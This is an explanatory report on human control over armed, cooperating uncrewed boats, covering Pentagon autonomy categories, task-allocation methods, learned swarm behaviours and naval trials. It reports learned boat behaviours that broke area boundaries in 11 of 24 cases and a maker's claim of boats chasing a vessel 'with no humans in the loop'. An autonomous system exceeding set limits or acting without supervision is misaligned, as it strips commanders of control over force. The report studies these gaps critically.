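# Human control over armed, cooperating uncrewed boats

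## What armed boat swarms are and where a person can intervene

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that operates with nobody aboard, steered either remotely by a person or by its own software. Navies want USVs for surveillance, tracking submarines and clearing mines, and increasingly for fighting. Some carry weapons, and others, called one-way attack boats, carry explosives and blow up when they hit their target. The United States has used armed USVs in combat since July 2026.

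Navies also want these boats to cooperate. Under cooperative autonomy, several vessels share information and divide tasks through their software, without a person directing each one. A few people could then run a large group, but it becomes hard to say what they still control. They may not have chosen the particular ship that the group attacks, and they may learn of the attack too late to call it off. Diplomats and lawyers discuss this problem in terms of "meaningful human control", a disputed standard that requires people to understand, direct and answer for each use of force.

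### Remote control, self-navigation and swarms

In the simplest arrangement, one person steers one boat by radio, watching its camera feed and working its rudder and throttle from a console. If the radio link fails, nobody is steering the boat.

A boat that navigates by itself needs far less human attention. In 2026 the US Navy ran sea trials for a new class of medium-sized vessel. Each boat had to cover more than 360 nautical miles in roughly 26 hours on a single input from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. The Navy also tested how well each vessel perceived its surroundings and whether it could follow the international rules for preventing collisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*.

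Several boats can attack one target together while each has its own operator. The operators coordinate over a voice channel or through a plan they made beforehand, so the boats don't need to exchange information. Soldiers have long called this swarming. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes it as a tactic in which units converge on a target from several directions, and cites fourth-century horse archers as an early case.

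A robotic swarm is a group of vessels that coordinate their behaviour among themselves. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli offer a similar working definition but acknowledge that experts have not agreed on one. Specialists also disagree about the minimum size, with some accepting two machines and others requiring at least forty. Size alone does not make a group a swarm, however. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded every one of them, so they were not coordinating among themselves.

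An onlooker can rarely tell these arrangements apart without knowing the software. MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* describes a 25-second video, released by US Central Command, of small boats approaching a pier at the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas in an attack that used three of them. The boats in that footage could have been controlled by three separate operators or could have been working as a swarm.

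### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons classify these systems by a person's place in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without supervision. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because another boat has their attention or the radio has failed, a system with a human in the loop will not attack, but one with a human on the loop will.

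The Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, uses three categories of its own:

- A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself, but an operator can override it.
- An autonomous weapon, after someone has switched it on, can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator", in the wording that DefenseScoop (2023) quoted when the current policy took effect.

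The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, pairs the semi-autonomous category with "in the loop", operator-supervised with "on the loop" and autonomous with "out of the loop".

The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person is on the loop, supervising it. A weapon can count as semi-autonomous without an operator approving each hit, because the selected target may be a group. The policy's own examples include a "particular flotilla of enemy vessels", as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted in July 2026. If an officer selects a flotilla, software could then decide which vessel to strike and which boat to use.

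It is unclear how far such a selection extends. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical drone swarm on its way to attack a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Pentagon policy does not settle whether the drones may hunt them one by one, because it does not specify how narrowly an operator must define the group. The same question arises with ships, which can also scatter.

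The categories also depend more on the operator's role than on the machine's sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in a later edition of its primer. The same weapon can therefore change category when its users change their procedures. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack, which would put that person in the loop. Just Security compares the two descriptions and concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone chooses to let it act alone.

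The Pentagon's categories come from its policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. In mid-2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

### Steering and attacking are separate

A boat can be very good at sailing itself and still be unable to attack anything. Seahawk, a prototype USV that the American firm Leidos built for the US Navy, is an example. A company executive said its machinery could run for months without maintenance or a crew, but it carried no weapons when Leidos delivered it in 2021, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, however much of the steering their software does.

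The reverse combination also exists. The directive has a provision for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vessels. Sailors steer the ship, while the weapon can select an incoming threat and fire at it.

A vessel's place in this scheme can change with its cargo. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Takes First Big Unmanned Step, Buying 30 Production MUSV Hulls* reports that Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII), an American shipbuilder, envisions roles for its Romulus USV that include surveillance, mine clearance and strike. This is the manufacturer's claim, but it is partly supported by the design, which has a long open deck for interchangeable loads. The navigation software could stay much the same whether the deck holds sonar or missiles, but the question of who decides to attack arises only when it holds missiles.

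Steering and attacking are hard to separate in a one-way attack boat, because the software that steers it over the last stretch of water is also carrying out the attack. The boat is still semi-autonomous if an operator chose the target before that final run, but it is an autonomous weapon if the software chose the target. Semi-autonomous flying munitions already exist. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing an operator-selected target after losing the radio link.

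### From detection to the order to stop

These labels are harder to apply to a group of boats because they describe a single "weapon system", while a swarm spreads its functions over many hulls. If twelve boats all need an operator's approval before they fire, a person is in the loop. But software may have detected an unidentified vessel or object (a "contact"), identified it, and selected it from dozens of others to show the operator. Determining how much a person controls therefore requires examining each function separately.

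| Function | What happens | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors on one or more boats pick up a contact | Before launch, by fixing the area and hours of the search; later, by watching the sensor picture |
| Identify | Software proposes what the contact is | By confirming or rejecting the label, or asking for a closer look |
| Assign | A task-allocation procedure settles which boat does which job | By approving or changing the plan, or keeping some boats out of it |
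| Manoeuvre | The boats move into position | By setting boundaries for them, or recalling them |
| Authorise | A person with the authority to do so permits an attack | By approving or refusing; with a human on the loop, by vetoing |
| Attack | A boat fires or strikes the target | By aborting, if the weapon and the radio link still allow it |
| Stop | The boats break off | By ordering one boat or the whole group to stop, and checking that each has complied |

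Real operations need not follow this order. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a swarm in which a person chooses the target and authorises the group as a whole to attack it. The swarm then selects which members should attack, based on criteria such as distance and payload. Authorisation comes before assignment, so the person approves the attack without knowing which machine will make it or what it will carry. A commander could also give permission much earlier, before the boats leave harbour. That leaves more time for the situation to change. For example, the target may surrender, or a fishing boat may drift alongside it.

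Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think that directly controlling each robot in a large swarm is both impossible and counterproductive, and that human control therefore has to shift to the group. They accept that traditional forms of control remain possible with a small number of vehicles, and there were only three boats at Bandar Abbas.

Stopping comes last in the table, but an operator may need it at any moment after launch. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off. It also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to break off or get further input from an operator.

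Further human input depends on a radio link, but the US Navy's specification for medium USVs calls for a boat that can cut all radio emissions on command and continue to operate autonomously, according to Military Times' *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026). While its radio is silent, the boat may still be able to receive an order to stop, but it cannot report what it is doing, so whoever gives the order would be relying on old information.

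### Why navies want fewer operators than boats

MarineLink's article, an opinion column that favours the boats, describes the old way of working as "One uncrewed system, many joysticks, many operators." When a ship launches the boats, their operators and technicians have to sail with it. Each of them needs a bunk and meals and creates administrative work, which requires more people. If ten boats each need one person at the controls around the clock, and each person stands one eight-hour watch a day, the ship needs room for thirty operators as well as the technicians.

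Figures for aircraft suggest how much swarms could reduce staffing. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite an estimate that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people, and they report one expert's view that a whole swarm might need only one. This comparison overstates the reduction, because boats need fuel and repairs no matter who or what steers them, and a week-long mission needs more than one operator.

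Radio capacity also limits remote steering. A person who steers by camera needs continuous video from the boat and must continuously send commands back, so ten boats need ten times the capacity. In war, an enemy will try to jam those signals or replace them with false ones. A boat that steers itself needs only occasional orders and short status reports. The Navy's specification for medium USVs requires the vessel to monitor its own condition and report it to a control station.

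Another argument is sailors' safety. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's most senior officer, has said that medium USVs can be "placed at risk without placing Sailors at unnecessary risk". This is a good reason to take crews off boats, but it supports having fewer operators only where those operators must sit in a ship close to the fighting.

Having fewer operators does not necessarily reduce human authority over attacks, at least with small groups of boats. In a demonstration organised by the US military's Joint Staff, one operator directed three boats from the American maker MARTAC to swarm a target. A MarineLink column describes the operator as "either in-the-loop or on-the-loop" but does not specify which. One person could fill either role with three boats, so readers cannot tell whether the boats would have waited for approval.

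### The fleet in late 2026

Small boats have seen the most action. The Corsair, a 24-foot USV from the American company Saronic Technologies, rescued two US Army helicopter pilots from Iranian waters in 2026, and the boats at Bandar Abbas were also Corsairs. The US Navy had only four medium vessels, which it was using to develop the rest of the programme. On 29 September it announced an order for thirty more, ten each from Saronic, HII and Galliano Marine Services, at an average of $40 million per vessel. The first should arrive before the end of fiscal year 2027, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026), and the Navy hopes to have thirty in the Indo-Pacific by 2030. Trevithick (2026) observed in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* that the Navy has "persistently struggled" to field larger fleets of USVs. The new vessels can carry weapons, but the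 order does not amount to an armed swarm, because the published accounts of the trials describe seamanship and endurance and do not mention attacking or cooperating. That autumn Seahawk, which is 42 metres long, became the first vessel of its kind to deploy with an American carrier strike group, that of the USS Theodore Roosevelt. The Maritime Executive gives 8 October as the date the carrier left San Diego, while The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* puts it in late September. The Navy has not disclosed what Seahawk is carrying. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told an Army conference, "Imagine having more guns out there," but this does not confirm that Seahawk is armed. The Pentagon is still setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous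 Warfare Command*, that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the work two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

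## How the boats divide the work among themselves

Software, rather than the person who sends out a group of cooperating boats, usually assigns each boat its job and reassigns the jobs whenever the situation changes. Most of the published research concerns unarmed boats that guard a ship, take water samples or look for swimmers, but the same methods could assign armed tasks.

### One cycle, from sensing to reassignment

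Suppose three unarmed boats are patrolling a bay when a motorboat enters it. Each boat's radar and cameras cover only the water nearby, so perhaps only one detects the motorboat. Software on that patrol boat estimates the motorboat's position, course and speed.

The boats then exchange messages. In some systems, they report what they have detected and build a shared "world model", a running list of vessels, hazards and the group's own boats. In others, they send only a few numbers showing how highly each boat's software rates each job.

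The boats then divide the tasks, with one inspecting the motorboat while the other two keep patrolling. Robert Brizzolara, who oversaw a harbour-protection demonstration for the US Office of Naval Research, told Defense Daily that the four patrol boats in it also shared a common picture of the area before dividing the tasks.

The boat that has to inspect the motorboat now needs a route. One program sets waypoints that keep the boat clear of land and shallow water, and another picks its heading and speed for the next few moments. *Safe Maritime Navigation with COLREGS Using Velocity Obstacles*, by Kuwata, Wolf and colleagues, describes a program of the second kind. It takes in a nearby waypoint, a preferred speed and a list of hazards, and produces a new velocity once a second.

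The same calculation handles collision avoidance. The program subtracts the other vessel's velocity from the boat's own. If the result points at the other vessel (enlarged on the program's map to allow for the boat's own size), the two will collide unless one of them changes course or speed. The program rules out every heading and speed that would lead to a collision or break the international collision regulations (COLREGS). When another vessel crosses from the right, for example, the boat must give way and may not cut in front of it. The program then searches the remaining options for one that is close to the preferred velocity and keeps any possible collision far off in time. It could search a grid of 32 by 128 options in about a millisecond.

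COLREGS are hard to turn into software because they were written for sailors, who use judgement. Kuwata and colleagues point out that whether two vessels are in a "crossing" situation can depend on their speeds as well as their positions. Noisy sensors can also make a rule seem to apply one second and not the next. The team's program therefore keeps applying a rule until its conditions have failed several checks in a row, which also makes the boat's manoeuvre more obvious to people on other vessels.

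In the last step of the cycle, the boats reassign tasks, since a boat may break down or the motorboat may leave just as a second one arrives. Wolf, Rahmani and colleagues (2017) describe software that made a new task list and redistributed the work when a vessel appeared or disappeared, or when one of the group's own boats changed condition.

In one river test, the boats exchanged messages once a second and recalculated their headings and speeds four times a second. Nobody could approve each change at that pace, but a supervisor can limit where the boats operate, which jobs the software may assign and which changes it may make without approval.

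### The computer that drives and the computer that decides

Engineers often divide a boat's software between two computers, called the "frontseat" and the "backseat". The backseat computer receives sensor data and messages, chooses the boat's job, and calculates a desired heading and speed. The frontseat computer turns that heading and speed into commands for the motors and rudder, and corrects for wind and waves.

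Paine, Bizyaeva and Benjamin (2025), in *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming*, used this arrangement on boats from several manufacturers. Their backseat computer was a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap circuit board popular with hobbyists. A team can change how its boats cooperate by replacing the backseat software, without changing the steering.

The split also affects where people can place limits. The frontseat computer receives a heading and a speed but no reason for them, so it would steer towards a contact the same way whether the aim was to inspect it or ram it. Any rule about what the boat may do to a contact therefore has to be built into the backseat software or a separate lock on the weapon. After an incident, an investigator could trace the boat's path from the frontseat log but would need the backseat log to find out which job took it there.

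### Sharing out jobs by auction

In an auction, the software on each boat calculates a "bid" for every job, such as the boat's travel time. The lowest bid wins. Suppose three unarmed boats, A, B and C, have to inspect three contacts, and their travel times in minutes are as follows.

| Boat | Contact 1 | Contact 2 | Contact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 |

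The simplest auction accepts the lowest bid, removes that boat and that contact, and repeats. Boat A wins contact 1 with a bid of 2 minutes. Boat C then wins contact 2 with the lowest remaining bid, 7 minutes. Boat B has to take contact 3, which is 10 minutes away. The total is 2 + 7 + 10 = 19 boat-minutes of travel.

A better assignment sends A to contact 2, B to contact 1 and C to contact 3, for a total of 4 + 3 + 8 = 15 boat-minutes. The last inspection also starts after 8 minutes instead of 10. The simple auction does not produce this assignment because it gives contact 1 to A rather than B, which saves one minute at the start but adds more than that later.

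Three boats can be assigned to three contacts in only six ways, so a computer can check them all. Ten boats can be assigned to ten contacts in more than 3.6 million ways. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best assignment without trying each one, but it needs the whole table of travel times. The simple auction doesn't need any one computer to hold the whole table. Each boat keeps a list of the lowest bid it has received for each contact, passes the list to its neighbours and gives up a contact when a lower bid arrives. Two boats may head for the same contact until their lists match.

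If boat B breaks down before any of the boats have moved, the two remaining boats can each take one contact. The choice that uses the fewest boat-minutes, 9 in total, sends A to contact 1 and C to contact 2, leaving contact 3 uncovered until one of them is free. Under the simple auction, A and C already had those jobs, so neither changes. Under the better assignment, A was due to inspect contact 2 and C was due to inspect contact 3, so both get new jobs, and an operator who had looked away for a moment would find every assignment changed.

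Contact 3 is left uncovered only because it is far away. The bids measure travel time, but contact 3 might be the most important contact. A supervisor who insisted on covering it could send A to inspect contact 1 and C to inspect contact 3. This would take 10 boat-minutes, one more than the minimum, and leave contact 2 uncovered. People therefore exercise much of their control before the auction, when they decide what the bids should measure and which jobs the group must not drop. During the mission, they can correct the result only if the software shows which contacts are uncovered as well as each boat's jobs.

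### Four ways of coordinating

A group of boats can divide its jobs in several ways. A central planner is one computer, on shore or aboard a vessel, that collects all the information and assigns each boat its job. In a hierarchy, some boats or computers pass orders to others, so a person might direct three group leaders instead of twelve boats. In coordination by agreement, the boats exchange bids or preferences until they settle on an allocation. In emergent coordination, each boat follows simple rules about its surroundings, such as keeping a set distance from its neighbours, and a group pattern results without the boats ever allocating jobs.

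| Arrangement | What a person can command | What a person can predict | What an investigator can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | The whole plan, or any one boat's job | Each boat's job, because a complete plan exists before the boats carry it out | Most of the decision, from one computer's log |
| Hierarchy | Each subgroup's task, through its leader | Which subgroup will do a job, but not always which boat | The chain of orders, if the logs of the leaders survive |
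| Agreement among members | The goals, the costs that count and the limits | The likely allocation, unless messages arrive late or two options score almost equally | The decision, but only by combining logs from many boats |
| Emergent behaviour | The rules, the area and the start and end of the mission | The general pattern, but rarely one boat's part in it | Each boat's movements; the reason for the group's behaviour may need a simulation |

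Paine and colleagues describe the engineering side of this trade-off. Central methods can come close to the best possible plan, but they need complete information, which no boat has in practice. Emergent methods work with very large groups and survive the loss of members, but they often handle complicated allocation problems poorly. Agreement falls between the two, because it requires more detailed messages than emergent coordination but doesn't require any boat to gather complete information.

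Central planning is attractive for human control because one person can read the whole plan. But it depends on one computer and its radio links to every boat, and a navy that expects jamming will be reluctant to rely on either. Boats that agree on the division of work among themselves avoid this weakness, but the evidence of how they decided is spread across them. If some are one-way attack boats, their part of the evidence is lost with them unless they have already transmitted it.

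Designers can also mix the arrangements. For example, each boat can run a central planner's calculation for itself. If all the boats start from the same data, they will arrive at the same plan without negotiating, but otherwise their plans may differ.

### Agreement without a central computer

Paine and colleagues tested a form of agreement that they call census-based autonomy. Each boat's software keeps a number for each available job, which the researchers call an "opinion", and adjusts it using a weighted count of its neighbours' numbers. With two jobs, such as patrolling and waiting near a ship, a single number *z* is enough. A positive *z* means patrol and a negative *z* means wait. In simplified form it changes according to this equation:

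rate of change of *z* = −*d* × *z* + *u* × *S*(own opinion and neighbours' opinions, weighted) + *b*

The first term pulls the boat back towards neutral, and *d* sets how hard. In the second, *u* sets the boat's attention to opinions, and the function *S* levels off so that no opinion can grow without limit. The last term, *b*, contains the boat's own information, such as the state of its battery. Positive weights draw the boats towards the same job, while negative weights spread them over different jobs.

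The value of *u* strongly affects how predictable the group is. Below a critical value, opinions fade and the group makes no choice. Just above it, a small change in what one boat detects can change the whole group's choice. At higher values, the group holds to its decision more firmly but adapts less readily. An engineer sets *u* before the mission, and an operator watching the boats on a map would have no direct way to see it.

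In the field tests, each opinion message was about 22 to 25 bytes, and the boats sent one every second. Eight boats each sending a separate copy to all seven others would send at most 1,400 bytes a second in total, a tiny fraction of what live video needs. A computer on shore monitored the boats but took no part in their decisions. If a neighbour's messages stopped for two seconds, a boat left that neighbour out of its count.

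In a test on the Charles River, next to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seven small USVs protected a larger one from two intruders. One intruder followed a fixed pattern, and a person drove the other at will. In each of the five intrusions the researchers tabulated, the boats with the least distance to travel went to meet the intruder, as a central planner would have chosen. Boats with fuller batteries generally patrolled while those with emptier ones waited. When they swapped places, the balance was disrupted for 5 to 38 seconds, and for longer around intrusions and during an emergency move to avoid river traffic.

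This is good evidence that boats can divide known contacts among themselves without a central computer. However, the protected vessel broadcast the intruders' positions to all of the boats, so they relied on a single source of information and did not have to work out which contacts were intruders.

The researchers also ran a two-hour night search in which eight boats looked for simulated blooms in the water and took samples. They limited the boats' radio range to 160 metres, and no boat stayed in contact with all seven others throughout. One boat failed and later rejoined, and the rest carried on without help from the operators. When one boat detected a simulated storm, all eight moved to another zone as intended, but a false detection could presumably have moved them too.

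Negotiation appeared to add less in a third set of tests, which used games of capture the flag between teams of three boats. In 200 simulated games against a default strategy, the census-based team won 89% of the time. Against a team with the same individual behaviours that did not share opinions, it won 50.6%, drew 11.7% and lost the rest. Paine and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from the design of each boat's behaviour, though they think sharing opinions might matter more in larger teams.

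### Behaviour learned in simulation

In census-based autonomy, engineers write the behaviours and the boats choose among them. In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026) had a computer develop the team behaviour instead. The boats had to reach imaginary swimmers scattered over an area of 100 by 60 metres. The software gave the boats rough directions to the swimmers.

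The researchers gave each boat a population of 50 small neural networks, programs that use adjustable numerical weights to turn sensor readings into a heading and speed. A computer assembled networks into teams, ran them through simulated missions, kept the better networks, altered them slightly and tried again, for a total of 30,000 missions. To score a boat, it compared the number of swimmers the team reached with the number it would have reached without that boat. Two boats that visited the same swimmer got no credit for it, so the networks learned to spread out.

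Engineers programmed the collision rules separately instead of having the boats learn them. They also programmed a behaviour that steered a boat back if it strayed towards the edge of the area. During the mission, each boat combined these two sets of preferences with its learned ones, using fixed weights. A separate safety program could override the result to prevent an imminent collision. No central computer coordinated the boats once they were on the water.

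Gonzalez and colleagues compared the learned behaviour with a simple hand-written one, which steered each boat towards the middle of the swimmers it could sense. They ran three trials with eight boats and 40 swimmers, and two with four boats and 20 swimmers. They repeated the four-boat trials with a boat whose human driver deliberately broke the right-of-way rules and tried to block the team. The training had not included any such boat. Adding up the trials gives these totals:

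| Trials | Behaviour | Swimmers reached in 300 seconds | Close encounters (under 8 m) | Near misses (under 4 m) | Times a boat left the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight boats | Learned | 111 of 120 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Eight boats | Hand-written | 115 of 120 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Four boats, no disruption | Learned | 38 of 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four boats, no disruption | Hand-written | 37 of 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
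| Four boats, disruptive boat | Learned | 35 of 40 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Four boats, disruptive boat | Hand-written | 39 of 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Neither behaviour was clearly better. The learned teams of eight travelled 11% to 31% less distance than the hand-written ones, but in every trial they took longer to reach all 40 swimmers. When the disruptive boat was present, the learned teams reached slightly fewer swimmers and had more close encounters than without it. The boats avoided collisions, which is encouraging because their training had not prepared them for a hostile driver, but two trials are too few to show how often they would do so.

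The column about leaving the area matters most for human control. Three trials each used eight boats with learned behaviour, and in 11 of those 24 cases the boat left the area. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that the rescue behaviour could overpower the one that kept boats in bounds, and they suggest giving the boundary more weight. But more weight would not make the boundary a firm limit, because it would still compete with other behaviours. A commander who has promised that a group of armed boats will stay within certain waters would need a separate mechanism that the mission software cannot override.

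Even a separate safety program may not keep boats far enough apart. The program was meant to keep them 13 metres apart, but some still came within 4 metres of each other. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that river currents, which their model did not include, can push boats together.

Adjusting the weights gives people a useful form of control. In a separate simulation with four rescue boats among eight disruptive ones, the researchers gradually increased the priority of the collision rules without retraining the networks. The learned teams could reach more swimmers only by accepting more near misses, so a person could choose the balance between the two. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that a cautious team running out of time might shift its own priorities during a mission. That seems reasonable for a rescue, but in an armed group it would let software decide that the mission had become important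 enough to take more risk with other people's vessels.

### CARACaS, the US Navy's cooperative software

The US Navy has used software called CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing) in several of its projects with cooperating boats. The software comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), better known for its planetary rovers. JPL's *Autonomy and Perception for Uncrewed Sea Surface Vehicles* explains that rovers and uncrewed boats both work in unstructured surroundings, rely on their own sensors and get only occasional instructions from people far away.

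Tech Briefs described CARACaS in 2008 as having three main parts. A perception engine processes sensor data, a planning engine decides what the boat should do, and a behaviour engine turns the plan into actions. The perception and planning engines share a world model, so the plan changes when new sensor data changes the model.

The planning engine uses a program called CASPER. It takes a set of goals and the boat's current state and produces a plan that meets as many of the goals as it can within the available resources and the operating rules. When a conflict arises, such as two activities needing more power than the boat has, CASPER repairs that part of the plan instead of starting again. This saves time, partly because the program does not need to store its intermediate plans. An investigator could therefore find out which alternatives it had discarded only if engineers had added a separate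 record. CASPER can also work without the rest of CARACaS. JPL set out to connect it to another developer's behaviour engine in *UUV Dynamic High Level Planner*, a project for underwater vehicles.

The behaviour engine combines the recommendations of several behaviours, such as following a route and avoiding a hazard, into one action that is "good enough" for all of them. JPL, which developed the engine, assembles these behaviours with formal mathematical methods and claims that this makes their performance predictable and avoids unwanted emergent behaviour. This claim concerns how the behaviours fit together, and a verified behaviour can still steer a boat to the wrong place if the world model is wrong. JPL later added the collision-avoidance program that Kuwata and colleagues describe, which sends velocity commands to the boat through its internal data network.

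The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* reports that the boats gained the ability to collaborate on task allocation after a 2014 demonstration, and the Navy then tried it in a harbour patrol in 2016. Wolf and colleagues list four main behaviours from that patrol: patrolling, tracking vessels, inspecting them to infer their intent, and trailing suspicious ones. They stress that CARACaS recognised which tasks needed doing as well as carrying them out. A person could therefore order a patrol without ordering the inspection of a particular boat, whereas in the auction example somebody has already decided that there are three contacts to inspect.

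The Navy has also used CARACaS for boats that play the enemy in exercises. According to JPL's *Fast Formation Control for Multiple Autonomous Seaborne Test Vehicles*, these boats mostly needed one operator each, and the project aimed to let a single operator run a group of adjustable size. *Swarms of Pirates* (2022) describes how such a group can keep formation. Each boat holds a set position relative to a "virtual leader", a moving point that software calculates. When the formation changes, the software assigns the boats to their new places. This resembles a hierarchy, except that the leader is not a boat and cannot sink or break down.

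JPL's accounts differ over whether a person is "in the loop". Vander Hook, Seto and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous swarms of high speed maneuvering surface vessels*, describe human-in-the-loop control of the exercise boats, while JPL's *USV Swarm II Demo, 2016* (2016) credits the harbour-patrol software with "eliminating the need for an operator in the loop". In the harbour patrol, the phrase refers to assigning tasks to the boats, which Wolf and colleagues explain nobody had to do during the mission, although a supervisor could monitor the boats and deal with exceptions. None of the four tasks was an attack, so the patrol did not test whether the software would wait for a person to approve one.

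## What trials of cooperating boats have shown

In the published trials, small groups of boats have patrolled, escorted a ship or surrounded an intruder. The table lists the main ones.

| Place and date | Boats | Task | Human role, as reported | Who describes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James River, US, 2014 | Up to 13, probably 5 of them cooperating | Escort a ship, then surround an intruder | A sailor would have to start any weapons fire | US Navy |
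| Chesapeake Bay, US, 2016 | 4 | Patrol a harbour approach and trail intruders | A supervisor watched and could override | US Navy |
| Wanshan islands, China, 2018 | 56 | Change formation and avoid reefs | Unclear | Chinese press |
| Dapeng Bay, Taiwan, 2025 | 6 | Move in formation | One command station | Taiwanese press |
| Joint Staff demonstration, US, probably 2025 | 3 | Find a vessel and surround it | One operator | Trade press |
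| Zhuhai, China, March 2026 | "Multiple" | Patrol and block an intruder | People set the route and gave orders | Chinese media |
| Casiguran Sound, Philippines, 2026 | Not stated | Screen a ship coming into port | Soldiers operated the boats | US Army |
| Pacific, 2026 | 6 | Escort a ship and counter an approaching vessel | "No humans in the loop" | The maker's chief executive |
| Pingtung, Taiwan, July 2026 | 2 | Find a vessel and escort it away | Unclear | The makers |

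### From the James River to Chesapeake Bay

In August 2014, the US Navy ran CARACaS on a group of small boats for two weeks on the James River in Virginia. The boats escorted a Navy ship until a simulated enemy vessel appeared, and then surrounded that vessel. According to the Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014), as many as 13 boats took part, under "either autonomous or remote control".

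Probably fewer than 13 boats were cooperating through their own software, although some reporters took all 13 to be autonomous. Baker, in the trade publication Naval Technology, counts five USVs working together in a fleet of up to 13 that also included crewed and remotely controlled craft. Navy photo captions support the lower figure. One, from NDU Press, describes four "remotely operated" target boats moving into blocking positions, and another, from Federal News Network, describes eight target boats doing so the next day. The five USVs and eight target boats add up to 13, but this may be a coincidence, since Baker's total also includes crewed boats.

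The boats combined their sensor data into a shared picture of their surroundings. This was an achievement, as Breaking Defense's *Swarm 2* (2016) explains, because software can easily mistake one vessel seen from two angles for two vessels. Each boat then chose its own action from only two behaviours, escort and attack. Since all the boats ran the same program, they tended to react in the same way. If two intruders came, every boat might chase the first and let the second through. Testing one boat would not reveal this fault, because chasing the nearest intruder is sensible for a lone boat.

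The Navy said that a sailor supervising the mission would have to initiate any weapons fire. This referred to future use, as published accounts of the trial do not mention any firing. Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then chief of naval research, also claimed that autonomous boats could have stopped the attack on the USS Cole in 2000, when a small boat packed with explosives killed 17 sailors. The trial is weak evidence for this because the organisers supplied the enemy vessel, whereas boats guarding the Cole would have had to recognise one small craft as an attacker before it came close.

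In the 2016 trial, four boats patrolled lower Chesapeake Bay between 6 September and 3 October, according to Motherboard. They guarded a fixed stretch of water instead of a moving ship. The main addition was task allocation. Brizzolara, of the Office of Naval Research, told reporters that in runs with two intruders, the group assigned one boat to shadow the first and kept three on patrol. When the second arrived, another boat went after it and two stayed behind. With the 2014 software, Brizzolara said, all four boats might have gone after the first intruder.

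The boats could also classify vessels from camera images, an ability the Office of Naval Research lists among the advances since 2014. Programmers had taught the software which types of craft counted as friendly and which as enemy. The boats let friendly types pass, but tracked and trailed enemy types. The supervisor could overrule the software by labelling a vessel friend or foe, but only needed to watch while the boats behaved correctly.

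Breaking Defense reports that the "enemy" label could also have triggered an attack if programmers had loaded that behaviour. Adding a single software module could therefore have made the boats attack suspicious vessels instead of following them, unless a separate control still required a sailor's approval.

Defense Daily reported that several government laboratories, universities and companies took part and that the Coast Guard observed, but the public descriptions of the result come from the Navy officials in charge. They described successful runs without saying how many runs there were or how often the software misclassified a vessel.

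### Escorting Army ships in 2026

Ten years later the US Army tried similar boats as escorts. The American company Havoc makes the Rampage, a 14-foot electric USV, and the Army has bought six prototypes. Paul Lwin, Havoc's chief executive, said that six Rampages had escorted an Army support vessel and responded on their own when another vessel approached. Burgess (2026) interviewed Lwin and reports in *Havoc USVs With SAIC Routers Escort Army Ship in Exercises* that this happened in the Pacific, and that a similar demonstration took place during Balikatan 2026, a joint exercise of the US and Philippine armed forces.

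Lwin showed Burgess a video of an earlier demonstration. In it, the six boats surround the ship, and a "threat vessel" approaches from ahead and to the left. The closest boat leaves the formation to meet it. When the threat vessel turns away, the closest boat pursues it and the other escorts close up again. Lwin called the pursuing boat a "kamikaze" boat. He said the boats had worked out how to protect the ship "with no humans in the loop".

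This account comes from the product's maker, and the film illustrating it shows a different event. The boat was chasing a vessel that had already turned away, but Burgess does not report whether anyone was supervising the chase or could have called it off, which is the most important point for human control. It is also unclear how the chase would have ended, since a Rampage can do only 15 knots and would fall behind a faster boat.

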